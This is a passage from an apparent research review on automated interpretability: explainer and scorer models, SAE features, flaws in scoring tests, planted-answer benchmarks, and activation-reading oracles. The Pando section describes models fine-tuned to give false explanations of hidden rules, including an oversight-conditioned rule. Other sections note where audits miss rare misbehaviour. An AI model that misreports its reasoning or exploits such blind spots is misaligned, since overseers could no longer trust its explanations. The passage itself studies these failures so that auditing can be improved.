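*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) also found mixed effects of scale in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect each of over 100 features from one or a handful of neurons. Early layers spread many features over combinations of neurons, while middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to higher-level features of the context. On average, larger models represented the features more sparsely, with fewer active neurons, but the trend varied by feature. Because the researchers had to choose the features in advance, this method can show that familiar concepts become easier to locate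 in larger models, but it can't detect concepts that the researchers lack.

### Better explainers level off

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues compared explainers by having them describe SAE features from the same subject model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. The explainers were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and a stronger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A person also described 100 of the features.

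The study used two tests that are simpler than predicting activations. In detection, the scorer uses a description to identify which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it checks whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature. The study tested each feature on 100 excerpts that activated it and 100 that did not, so random guessing scores about 0.5. The table shows median scores, with the older simulation score in the last column.

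| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Changing the explainer from Llama 8B to Llama 70B helped, but changing it from Llama 70B to Claude made almost no difference. Llama 8B is slightly smaller than the subject, yet its explanations had a fuzzing score 0.19 above that of a random description, compared with 0.25 for Llama 70B. So an explainer about the same size as its subject achieved about three quarters of the improvement achieved by one several times larger. This gives some support to the threshold view, at least for typical features.

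Scores varied much more between features than between explainers. With Llama 70B, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.67 to 0.86, a range about three times as wide as the gap between the two Llama models.

The plateau does not prove that explainer ability stops mattering. Paulo and colleagues say that Claude might have done better with a prompt tuned for it. The human descriptions also scored clearly higher in simulation, so explanations could still improve in ways the other two tests didn't detect. The scorer may also have missed details that made some explanations better.

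A more serious problem is that the excerpts were only 32 tokens long, about two dozen words. The researchers expected their method to do badly on features that depend on longer passages. They left those features for future work because explaining them would require either showing the explainer fewer examples or using a much more powerful explainer. The experiment couldn't fairly test, for example, a feature that tracks whether an argument contradicts something said three pages earlier. It therefore underrepresents the features for which a more capable explainer would probably help most.

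The team also tried explaining features by their effect on the model's output. They strengthened a feature, recorded which next tokens became more likely, and had Llama 8B summarize the change. One Gemma feature had no simple interpretation in terms of its inputs, but strengthening it made the model produce words associated with reputation. Bills and colleagues had earlier experimented with a related idea, next-token explanations.

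Paulo and colleagues think explaining a feature by its effect on the output could help when the subject is very capable. To explain a feature from its inputs, the explainer has to approximate the computation that leads up to it, which could be difficult if the subject is doing difficult work. The feature's effect on the output might still be simple. In their tests, features that scored badly on fuzzing had slightly better output explanations on average. But a feature's inputs and effects can both be complicated. For example, a feature that helps plan a long proof may not make any obvious set of next words more likely.

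### The choice of unit matters more than the explainer

Paulo and colleagues compared SAE features with ordinary neurons, using the same Llama 70B explainer and scorer throughout. They counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32 most active on that token, which made neuron activations sparser and improved the neurons' scores.

| Subject and unit | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
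| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAE with random, untrained features | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Replacing neurons with SAE features raised the fuzzing score by 0.14 for Gemma and 0.26 for Llama, while moving from an 8B to a 70B explainer raised it by only 0.06. For someone with a weak explainer, a limited budget would be better spent on finding good units to explain than on a larger explainer.

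The table also shows that the choice between neurons and SAE features changes which subject is easier to explain. Gemma's neurons score higher than Llama's, which do no better than the features of an untrained SAE, but Llama's SAE features score higher than Gemma's. Llama's SAE had twice as many features, which may account for some of its advantage. The finding that larger subjects get lower scores came from neurons, and it may not hold for features.

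*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, compared SAE features in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and Gemma 2 9B, which is about 70 times larger. In both models, the most specialized features responded mainly to syntax rather than meaning. Gemma's overall representation of meaning was denser and appeared in later layers. If the most specialized features of larger models also respond mainly to syntax, even a weak explainer should be able to describe many of them. Meaning would be harder to describe because it lies in the combined activity of many features.

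### A small explainer trained for the job

The explainers in these experiments were general-purpose models following a prompt. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce instead trained explainers specifically to describe neurons. They described all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, with separate descriptions for strongly positive and strongly negative activations.

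The researchers began with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. It wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and the researchers used a simulator to select the one that best predicted each neuron's activations. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce the selected descriptions. The tuned model wrote 25 descriptions for each neuron in the network, and descriptions of 8,000 of those neurons became training data for a second explainer, based on Llama 3.1 8B, the subject model. This explainer scored slightly higher than the tuned GPT-4o-mini.

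The best explainer in the study was a fine-tuned copy of the subject. It had no special access to its own internals, because it received text with the active tokens marked, as any other explainer would. The result shows that a model with enough good training examples can describe neurons from an equally capable network about as well as a commercial model can.

Choi and colleagues also compared the tuned GPT-4o-mini with a human expert on 100 neurons. The model's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. The expert was the highest scorer of four candidates and could revise each description after seeing its score, but wrote only about three per neuron, while the model had 25 attempts. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions much like the model's. When Llama 70B served as the simulator without special training, the averages fell to 0.38 for the model and 0.34 for the expert.

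Generating several descriptions of a neuron and keeping the best one can greatly improve the explanation. For one neuron, GPT-4o-mini's five candidate descriptions scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best described the neuron as firing on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the others included vague guesses about technical terms and stability. An experimenter who took one description at random would probably have concluded that GPT-4o-mini couldn't explain the neuron. The average score of the best candidate rose predictably with the number of attempts, with diminishing returns. After training, GPT-4o-mini needed only 50 attempts to do about as well as the original did with 150.

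A small model with training and 25 attempts can beat a larger one with a single attempt, which makes "a weaker explainer" hard to define. Experiments on capability therefore have to give every explainer the same training and number of attempts. Extra attempts help only if the scorer can identify the right description, as it could for the "ab" neuron.

### Depth, dictionary size and the choice of text

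OpenAI attributed the low scores of larger models to their depth, but later experiments found different patterns. Choi and colleagues found that average scores in Llama 3.1 8B fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again. Paulo and colleagues found that scores for Gemma's SAE features were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few. Scores didn't fall steadily with depth in either setup, so later layers can't be inherently harder to explain. GPT-2 XL may differ from newer models, or OpenAI's 2023 method may have been especially bad at describing what that model's later layers do.

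Neurons with several meanings are a problem for any comparison based on neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the texts that activate such a neuron into groups, one per concept, and writes a separate explanation for each. If larger subjects have more meanings per neuron, a method that allows only one description will do worse on them however capable the explainer is. Researchers could check for this by comparing the scores of the separate explanations.

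The number of features the SAE learns, called its dictionary size, is also a confound. Gemma's larger dictionary scored better than its smaller one, perhaps because narrower features are easier to describe. But about 30 percent of the larger dictionary's features fired no more than 200 times in ten million tokens, compared with about 10 percent for the smaller one, so the explainer had few examples for more of its features. Narrow features also need harder tests. Random excerpts rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature, so a description as broad as "legal text" may score well on a feature that fires only on indemnity clauses. Paulo and colleagues suggest using excerpts from similar features as counterexamples.

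The choice of excerpts can change the explainer's description of a feature. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only one feature's strongest activations, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When they sampled from the full range of activations, the description also covered "buff" and Buffy, the television character, and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For another feature, the strongest activations produced a good description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the wider sample produced a vague remark about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57. On average the wider sample scored slightly higher, 0.77 against 0.73, but neither method was better for every feature. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) adds that explanations based only on the highest activations are easy to manipulate, and recommends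 covering the entire range.

Differences of this kind probably help explain why two studies of Llama 3.1 8B disagree. Paulo and colleagues found the model's neurons barely more explainable than random features, while Choi and colleagues gave its neurons an average score of 0.61. Choi's team tested each description on 20 of the strongest excerpts and five random ones, handled positive and negative activations separately, and kept the best of 25 attempts. Paulo's team drew its activating excerpts evenly from all levels of activation. Both approaches are reasonable, but a description of what a neuron's strongest activations have in common may not describe what the neuron does the rest of the time.

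The 0.61 for Llama and the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL were measured with different explainers, simulators, prompts and test excerpts, so the gap between them doesn't show that the more capable subject is easier to explain.

### An experiment that would isolate the capability gap

A better experiment would keep the subject, layer, dictionary and excerpts the same and change only the explainer. The explainers should range from models far less capable than the subject to models well above it, with the same prompt, training and number of attempts for each. An open model of middling ability would be a more useful subject than a frontier model, because researchers can record its activations and use stronger models to find out what the weak explainers missed.

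Researchers should sort the features by how much ability it takes to recognize them. They could start with features whose meaning they can check without a language model, such as those that respond to code that crashes when run, or to chess positions that an engine can evaluate. They would give each explainer the correct description of a feature and ask it to pick out the matching examples. The least capable model that passes this test would set the feature's difficulty. In a separate test, each explainer would see the feature's activations and have to write the description itself.

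Using both tests would distinguish a model that fails to notice a concept from one that can't recognize it. GPT-4 would have passed a recognition test for typos and failed only the second test. A model that can't tell winning chess positions from losing ones, even when told what to look for, would fail both.

The quantity to measure is how much more a weak explainer loses on hard features than on easy ones. If *S* is the average explanation score, this is

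D = [S(strong, hard) − S(weak, hard)] − [S(strong, easy) − S(weak, easy)]

Suppose a strong explainer scores 0.80 on easy features and 0.70 on hard ones, and a weak explainer scores 0.74 and 0.35. The weak explainer scores 0.06 lower on easy features and 0.35 lower on hard ones, so *D* is 0.29. If only 5 percent of features are hard, the explainers' overall averages differ by about 0.07, barely more than the 0.06 gap on easy features. In an experiment on randomly chosen features, a weak explainer could therefore appear nearly as good as a strong one despite failing on the hard features. The comparison of Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Claude has this weakness.

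A large *D* would show that hard features need capable explainers, which both views can accept. To decide between the views, researchers would have to repeat the test on a weaker subject that has features for the same concepts. If an explainer describes "code that crashes" equally well in both subjects, the concept's difficulty is what matters. If it does worse on the stronger subject when the concept is the same and the features are equally clean, that would support the relative view. The scorer would have to recognize every concept in the test, or researchers could use the chess engine and the results of running the code instead.

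As of December 2026, no experiment with this design appears to have been published. Paulo and colleagues came closest by comparing different explainers on the same subject model. But their weakest explainer was about the same size as the subject, and they did not sort features by difficulty.

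## Experiments on whether explanation scores can be trusted

Simulation is hard for the scorer, which has to predict a value for every token from a one-sentence description. Many researchers now use easier tests. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the two dominant systems are OpenAI's simulation and Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, which costs about 150 times less to run. Delphi saves money by using open models and asking them simpler questions. Simpler questions allow a weaker model to do the scoring, but a worse explanation can also pass.

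### What each test demands of the scorer

In detection, the scorer judges only which texts activate the feature, so it has to recognize the concept but doesn't have to find the token responsible. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature, so it doesn't have to search for them.

Two features of Gemma 2 9B, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, show what the easier tests can miss. The description of one, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing gave the scorer either marked links or marked text that was probably not a link, so errors were unlikely. Simulation required predicting which part of the URL mattered, which the description didn't specify. The other description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information,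 scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scorer could match a marked "is" to the description but couldn't identify which sentences activated the feature, because many English sentences contain such a verb.

Human ratings offer some support for fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fit particular texts, and the ratings correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). But people can only rate descriptions of things they recognize.

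Limited access to the strongest closed models also pushes researchers toward the easier tests. The cheaper form of simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for tokens in its prompt, which the providers of these models don't reveal. Predicting one token at a time instead costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing, so researchers who want the most capable scorer may not be able to afford simulation, the most informative test.

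Other tests don't use classification. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes having a model write new texts from an explanation, then checking whether they activate the feature. The subject model's activations determine the result, but the test still depends on the writing model's ability to produce an example. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 with ten texts per explanation, and a significant fraction of the explanations led to texts that didn't activate the feature. The group couldn't tell whether the explanations or the writing model caused the failures.

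*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses intruder detection, in which a judge looks for the one text in a group that doesn't activate the feature. This method needs no explanation, so a badly worded one can't affect the result, but the judge still has to see what the other texts have in common.

### Scoring by changing the subject

The tests above measure how well a description predicts when a feature fires. Bills and colleagues also wanted to know whether a description accounted for the neuron's effect on GPT-2's output. Their ablation score, as Atkinson and Feucht set it out, compares three runs of the subject on the same text. In one, GPT-2 runs normally. In another, the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's real activations. In the last, the neuron stays fixed at its average value, which removes any information it carried. The score is

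ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

where *D* is the difference between the altered run's next-token probabilities and the normal run's, averaged over tokens and texts. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose fixing the neuron at its average produces a difference of 0.020, and using the predictions instead produces a difference of 0.005. The ablation score is then 1 − 0.005/0.020, or 0.75. Perfect predictions score 1, predictions that change the output as much as the average does score 0, and worse ones score below 0. If the neuron barely affects the output, both differences are close to zero and their ratio means little.

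The ablation score measures an effect on the subject, but it depends on the simulator's predictions. A simulator that can't recognize a forced win would put the wrong values into the network, so the correct description "forced wins" would get a low score. Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable proxy for the ablation score, but they used GPT-4 to simulate GPT-2, so their result isn't evidence about a simulator weaker than its subject.

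Paulo and colleagues devised an intervention score that uses the subject's output instead. They strengthen a feature, let the subject continue a text by up to eight tokens, and give the result to a scorer, Llama 3.1 8B. The score measures how much more probable the description is under the scorer given the altered text than given a normal continuation. Because a strong enough intervention makes any output predictable, they compare interventions that change the subject's output probabilities by the same amount. Trained SAE features scored higher than random ones, and the real descriptions scored higher than descriptions taken from other features.

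This kind of scorer only has to match a description to a few words of output. One example in its prompt pairs a sentence about oranges with "fruits and vegetables". A fairly weak model can make such a match, provided the feature's effect is as easy to see as in that example.

### Larger scorers give higher scores

The earlier comparison of explainers kept the scorer fixed. Paulo and colleagues also gave the same explanations to three different scorers. The table shows the median scores.

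| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Llama 70B gave higher scores than Llama 8B on all three tests. Claude gave higher scores than Llama 70B only on simulation, the hardest test, and slightly lower scores on detection. This is expected if most descriptions involve familiar concepts, because once a scorer can recognize them, more ability helps only when the task is difficult.

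Replacing the 70B scorer with the 8B one lowered the fuzzing score by 0.06, the same amount as replacing the 70B explainer. The two comparisons list identical medians and middle ranges for Llama 8B on fuzzing and detection, so one row may be a duplicate. But EleutherAI had already found, using GPT-2 features, that detection and fuzzing scores depend on the scorer's size even when the explanation stays the same.

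A difference of 0.06 is large for this research, twice the fuzzing gap between Gemma's large and small feature dictionaries. Two studies that use different scorers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which dictionary is better without either making a mistake. Similarly, if a laboratory upgrades its scorer whenever it releases a new model, its explanations could seem to be improving when they are not, or to be holding steady while they get worse.

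Rescoring a fixed set of old explanations with every new scorer would be a sensible precaution. EleutherAI found that scores from scorers of different sizes correlate, and suggested estimating a curve to convert between them. This could work for typical features, but not for a feature that the small scorer doesn't understand, because good and bad explanations of that feature would both score near chance, and converting the scores wouldn't separate them.

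More recent scorers agree fairly well with each other. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training SAEs, used GPT-5-mini to predict whether features would fire on unseen texts and repeated the scoring with GPT-5. The correlation between their scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE. GPT-5-mini also matched human answers 97.3 percent of the time, although its correlation with them was only 0.74. This can happen when "no" is the right answer for nearly every text. The two scorers and the people may also agree because they all know the same concepts.

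The explainer's and scorer's effects are even harder to separate when one model fills both roles. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses a single model to write the description and then predict activations from it. Upgrading that model changes the explainer and the scorer together, so a higher score could come from either.

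### Errors in GPT-4's best explanations

Huang and colleagues did the first thorough check of OpenAI's high-scoring explanations a few months after OpenAI published them. They randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. To test whether each neuron fired on text that fit its explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. To test whether the neuron also fired on text that didn't fit, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those passages fit the explanation.

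Neurons often failed to fire on text that matched their explanations, and often fired on text that didn't. The explanations' F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while explanations paired with random neurons scored zero. So GPT-4 had found something real about these neurons, but a user who relied on its labels would often be wrong. For example, the neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about a music class on Wednesday evening, but it didn't fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

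Within this sample, explanations with higher GPT-4 scores were no more accurate (the correlation between the original score and F1 was −0.1). All 300 explanations had scored between 0.8 and 1, and this narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect. However, a user choosing among the best explanations would also be limited to this range.

Huang and colleagues showed how a false explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "2000 and 2001". The five strongly activating excerpts in the original test all contain "2000", so the test can detect the error only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. The problem is the choice of excerpts rather than the simulator's ability, since GPT-4 knows what "2001" means.

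The second part of the study tested causal effects. Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has when the sentence mentions 2000 should change the answer to 2001. The tasks they ran on GPT-2 XL involved converting units, comparing numbers, choosing the tense of a verb and naming a capital city. The concepts behind these tasks cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations.

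On most of these tasks, swapping neurons chosen from GPT-4's explanations had about the same effect as swapping random neurons. Neurons labeled as numerical did somewhat better. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

Choosing neurons by their explanations missed others with a larger causal effect. When the researchers instead chose neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words, the same number of neurons had a far larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 percent of the causal effect. A network may spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, which would explain why single neurons failed, but not why neurons chosen by their explanations had less effect than an equal number chosen by their activations.

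GPT-3.5 wrote the test sentences, although it was weaker than the explainer it was checking. This worked because the concepts were ordinary. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found over 95 percent valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because the model receives whole tokens rather than individual letters. The researchers got around this limit by using a short program instead of GPT-3.5 for those explanations.

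### High scores without reading the explanation

Later studies also found problems with the test data. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of the smallest GPT-2. The texts that activate a feature were mostly 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation was on the middle token in 91 percent of cases. The other texts almost never had a mark on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, regardless of the explanation or the rest of the text, had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored those explanations.

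Neuronpedia hadn't saved the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code. If the program had placed the marks on the non-activating texts at random, the rule would still have scored 0.880. Another rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969.

OpenAI's original data has a comparable flaw. Each neuron's file lists its five most activating excerpts first. A rule that predicts "active" throughout those five and "inactive" everywhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 had no access to the order, so it couldn't have used it. But a score is weak evidence that the simulator understood the explanation if a rule that ignores the text can beat it.

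Chen found no sign that the scorers relied on the position of the marks, but only 16 test items per scorer could have revealed it. The study also did not show that the flaw puts features in the wrong order. The danger is greater when researchers train a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored texts without any explanations, and it scored 83 percent as high as the same model trained with them.

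To detect scorers that ignore explanations, researchers can give the scorer an explanation of a different feature. If the scorer uses explanations, its score should collapse. Chen tried this on natural text cut at random points, so the scorer couldn't use position as a clue. The best scorer, a commercial model called Jev, fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both were using the explanations. But Llama is about 65 times larger than the GPT-2 subject model, so passing this control doesn't show how it would do on a stronger subject.

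Scores can also change when the scorer stays the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) kept Gemini Flash as the scorer and varied the source of the texts, the random selection of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation on a model with 160 million parameters, the random selection of examples alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent.

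Average scores looked stable, but scores for individual features did not. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one random selection overlapped with the top ten on another about as often as expected by chance. An auditor who inspects only the highest-scoring features would therefore be choosing them largely arbitrarily.

Van der Ben and colleagues also disagree with Paulo and colleagues about fuzzing, the test that had come closest to human ratings. They found it unreliable under every change they tried, including rewording the explanation without changing its meaning. Detection and simulation scores were mostly stable under rewording. The two studies used different subjects and scorers, and a test can match human ratings on one set of texts without being stable across others. Still, a paraphrase shouldn't change the answers of a scorer that understood the explanation. EleutherAI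 had reported in 2024 that its scorer failed badly at spotting wrongly marked texts, and suspected that the task was too hard for it.

### Benchmarks with planted answers

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by building something whose correct explanation they already know. The OpenAI team made 19 artificial neurons this way. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) later contributed more than 2,000 functions, including mathematical formulas, operations on strings of letters, and artificial neurons that respond to topics such as road transport. Some functions have exceptions. For example, one returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America.

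Explainers in FIND can run a function on any input before describing it. The best one, built on GPT-4, still failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. It usually got the general behavior right but missed details, such as an exception for some of the inputs. Such mistakes are worrying for a safety audit, because an auditor would want to catch a model that behaves well except under one rare condition.

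FIND also shows how much the grading method matters. For functions on strings, GPT-4 described each function in words and wrote a program meant to reproduce it. Only 23 percent of the programs gave exactly the right outputs. A language model graded the descriptions by picking which of three input-output pairs fit each one, and it picked correctly 82 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Both grades are legitimate, but a description can be specific enough to identify the right example among three and still be too vague to compute the output.

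The grader was Vicuna-13B, a small open model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task. It matched correct descriptions to examples more accurately than GPT-4 did, which suggests that training can make up for a weak scorer's lack of general ability. However, an untuned copy of Vicuna had generated the artificial neurons' behavior. The grader might have an advantage because it shares its origins with the subject, and that advantage wouldn't carry over to a scorer from a different family.

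*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each version was trained to follow its own hidden rule, which uses between one and four of the ten. Some versions also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining themselves.

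GPT-5.1 then received ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and wrote a hypothesis about the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to new cases, and the score was the share of the model's decisions that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly. This test is demanding because the explanation has to be good enough for another model to act on.

For models with no training in explaining themselves, GPT-5.1 reached 75.0 percent without any tool. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each piece of information influenced the decision, raised this to 79.7 percent. SAE features with automatically written labels did not help, at 74.9 percent. When a model had learned to explain itself truthfully, prompting it for its reasons gave 81.8 percent, better than any tool. When it had learned to give false reasons, prompting gave 73.1 percent, slightly worse than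 ignoring what it said.

The failure of the labeled features is evidence against automated interpretability, though the labels may not be the cause. The SAEs came from a public collection made before the researchers planted the rules, so they may have had no features for those rules. The explainer was also far more capable than its two-billion-parameter subject. Pando therefore shows that explaining can fail even when the explainer is the more capable model, but it can't show how much worse the results get when the subject is more capable.

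A more fundamental limit of FIND and Pando is that people can only plant answers they know and can write down. Once GPT-4.1 has a rule like "yes if oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70", it can apply the rule by comparing a few values, so the hard part is discovering the rule. But a scorer that lacks the concept of "forced wins" or "compounds toxic to humans" still doesn't know which positions or compounds qualify after reading those words. A benchmark of rules that are easy to apply can therefore expose a weak explainer but will rarely expose a weak scorer.

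Researchers could narrow this difference by planting a concept that they can check but the scorer can't. For example, they might train a small model on a chess engine's verdicts and use a scorer that plays chess badly. This would be a useful imitation of the problem, but only for concepts that an engine or some other outside source can check.

### Telling a bad explanation from a weak scorer

A score depends on whether the explanation is good and whether the scorer can use it, and both are unknown. The table lists the four combinations.

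| Explanation | Scorer | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Able | High |
| Good | Unable | Low |
| Bad | Able | Low, unless the test texts are too easy |
| Bad | Unable | Low, unless the explanation is shallow or the data gives the answer away |

When a score is low, the best way to find out whether the explanation or the scorer is at fault is to test the scorer without the subject model. In the chess example, researchers would give the scorer the words "forced wins" and ask it to sort positions that an engine has already evaluated. If it sorts them well, a low score counts against the explanation. Otherwise, researchers should discard its score for that explanation.

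An explanation can score high because the test was too easy. Huang and colleagues' method addresses this by collecting texts that fit the explanation, including unusual ones, and checking whether the feature fires on them. Including texts for which two rival explanations lead to different predictions also helps. For example, a chess position with a quiet forced win and no attack on the king would distinguish "forced wins" from "attacking the king", though researchers need the engine to find one.

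Swapping in another feature's explanation tests whether a scorer uses the explanation at all, but a scorer can pass this control even if it can't recognize the concept being explained. For example, if researchers replace "forced wins" with "French legal prose", even a scorer that is bad at chess will stop picking out chess positions, and its score will fall. A stricter control would substitute a similar concept, such as "attacking the king". If a scorer makes the same predictions from both descriptions, it can't distinguish the two concepts, and its scores shouldn't be used to choose between them.

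If nobody can label the texts independently, researchers could still run a weaker check by giving the same explanation to a series of increasingly capable scorers. In the earlier chess example, a better scorer raised the score of the correct description but not that of the shallow one. If an explanation's score keeps rising, the available scorers may still be too weak to apply it fully. Paulo and colleagues' simulation scores do rise, from 0.26 to 0.33, but these are medians over many features and don't show which explanations gained. A rising score also wouldn't prove an explanation right, since better scorers make better predictions from vague or partly correct descriptions too.

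### What still works when the subject is stronger

Testing an explanation requires measurements of the subject model and a prediction to compare with them. Researchers can take the measurements however capable the subject is, by recording when a feature fires or by changing the feature and observing what happens to the output. A capability gap affects the step of turning the explanation into a prediction.

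Intervention methods make this prediction in different ways. Huang and colleagues did not need a scorer for their causal tests because they chose tasks with known answers, such as naming the capital of Canada. The ablation score needs a simulator that can predict the feature's value at each token. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score needs a model that can recognize the described effect in a few words of text. Their score should still work across a large capability gap when the effect is obvious, as with a feature that makes the subject write about food. It would do poorly on a feature that makes a proof more elegant or a chess move slightly stronger, because the scorer might not detect the difference.

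EleutherAI had a related difficulty with a feature in Pythia, a small open model. The feature seemed best described as promoting gendered pronouns. To score that description from the texts that activate the feature, the scorer has to predict whether Pythia would promote a gendered pronoun at each point. This is manageable for a small model, but if the subject is more capable than the scorer, its outputs may depend on factors the scorer can't take into account.

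Tests are most likely to remain useful when something other than a language model makes the prediction, as with the chess engine and the laboratory tests discussed earlier. An intervention alone would be less conclusive. In the toxicity example, strengthening the feature might make the subject warn people about a harmless compound, but that result would fit the labels "toxic compounds" and "compounds that a chemist would find suspicious" equally well.

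## Experiments with one model reading another's activations

The explainers discussed so far work from text, so a model that can't recognize a forced win in chess can't label a feature for forced wins. A trained reader is a language model fine-tuned to take the subject's activations as input and describe them in words. If the subject has already worked out that a position is winning, the reader might only have to translate that conclusion, which could be much easier than reaching it. Trained readers might therefore get around the capability gap, but in most experiments so far, a model has read its own activations or those of a closely related model.

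### How a trained reader works

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before its first layer. Researchers can replace one of the embeddings in one model, the reader, with an activation from another model, and the reader processes it as if it were a word. The rest of the prompt is ordinary text, such as "What does this mean at layer 12?". The researchers collect many activations with known descriptions or answers, and fine-tune the reader to produce those descriptions or answers.

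One model can read another's activations directly only if both models' activations are lists of the same length. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers and one in Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192. To let the larger model read the smaller one's activations, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used a projection, a matrix that converts a list of one length into a list of the other. Each layer of the subject needs its own matrix of about 34 million numbers (8,192 × 4,096), which the researchers trained together with the reader.

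In most setups, the reader model never receives the text that produced the activation. If it answers correctly, the answer came from the activation, from a clue in the question, or from a guess based on typical answers.

### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of each of four models (Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5) to answer open-ended questions about activations. Each fine-tuned copy, or oracle, read activations from its own original model or from versions of that model that the researchers had fine-tuned further, so there was essentially no capability gap.

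Their method adds the activation to the reader's own activation at a placeholder token, after the second layer, and leaves the embedding alone. If *h* is the reader's activation, *v* is the subject's and |*h*| and |*v*| are their lengths, the new value is

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

For example, if *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 200, the method divides *v* by 20 before adding it. This keeps an unusually large activation from overwhelming the rest of the prompt. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) also tried replacing the embedding, as natural language autoencoders do. This produced clearly worse readers of Qwen3 8B, though they didn't run a formal comparison.

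The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone to take. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from. These examples need no labels and can be made from any text.

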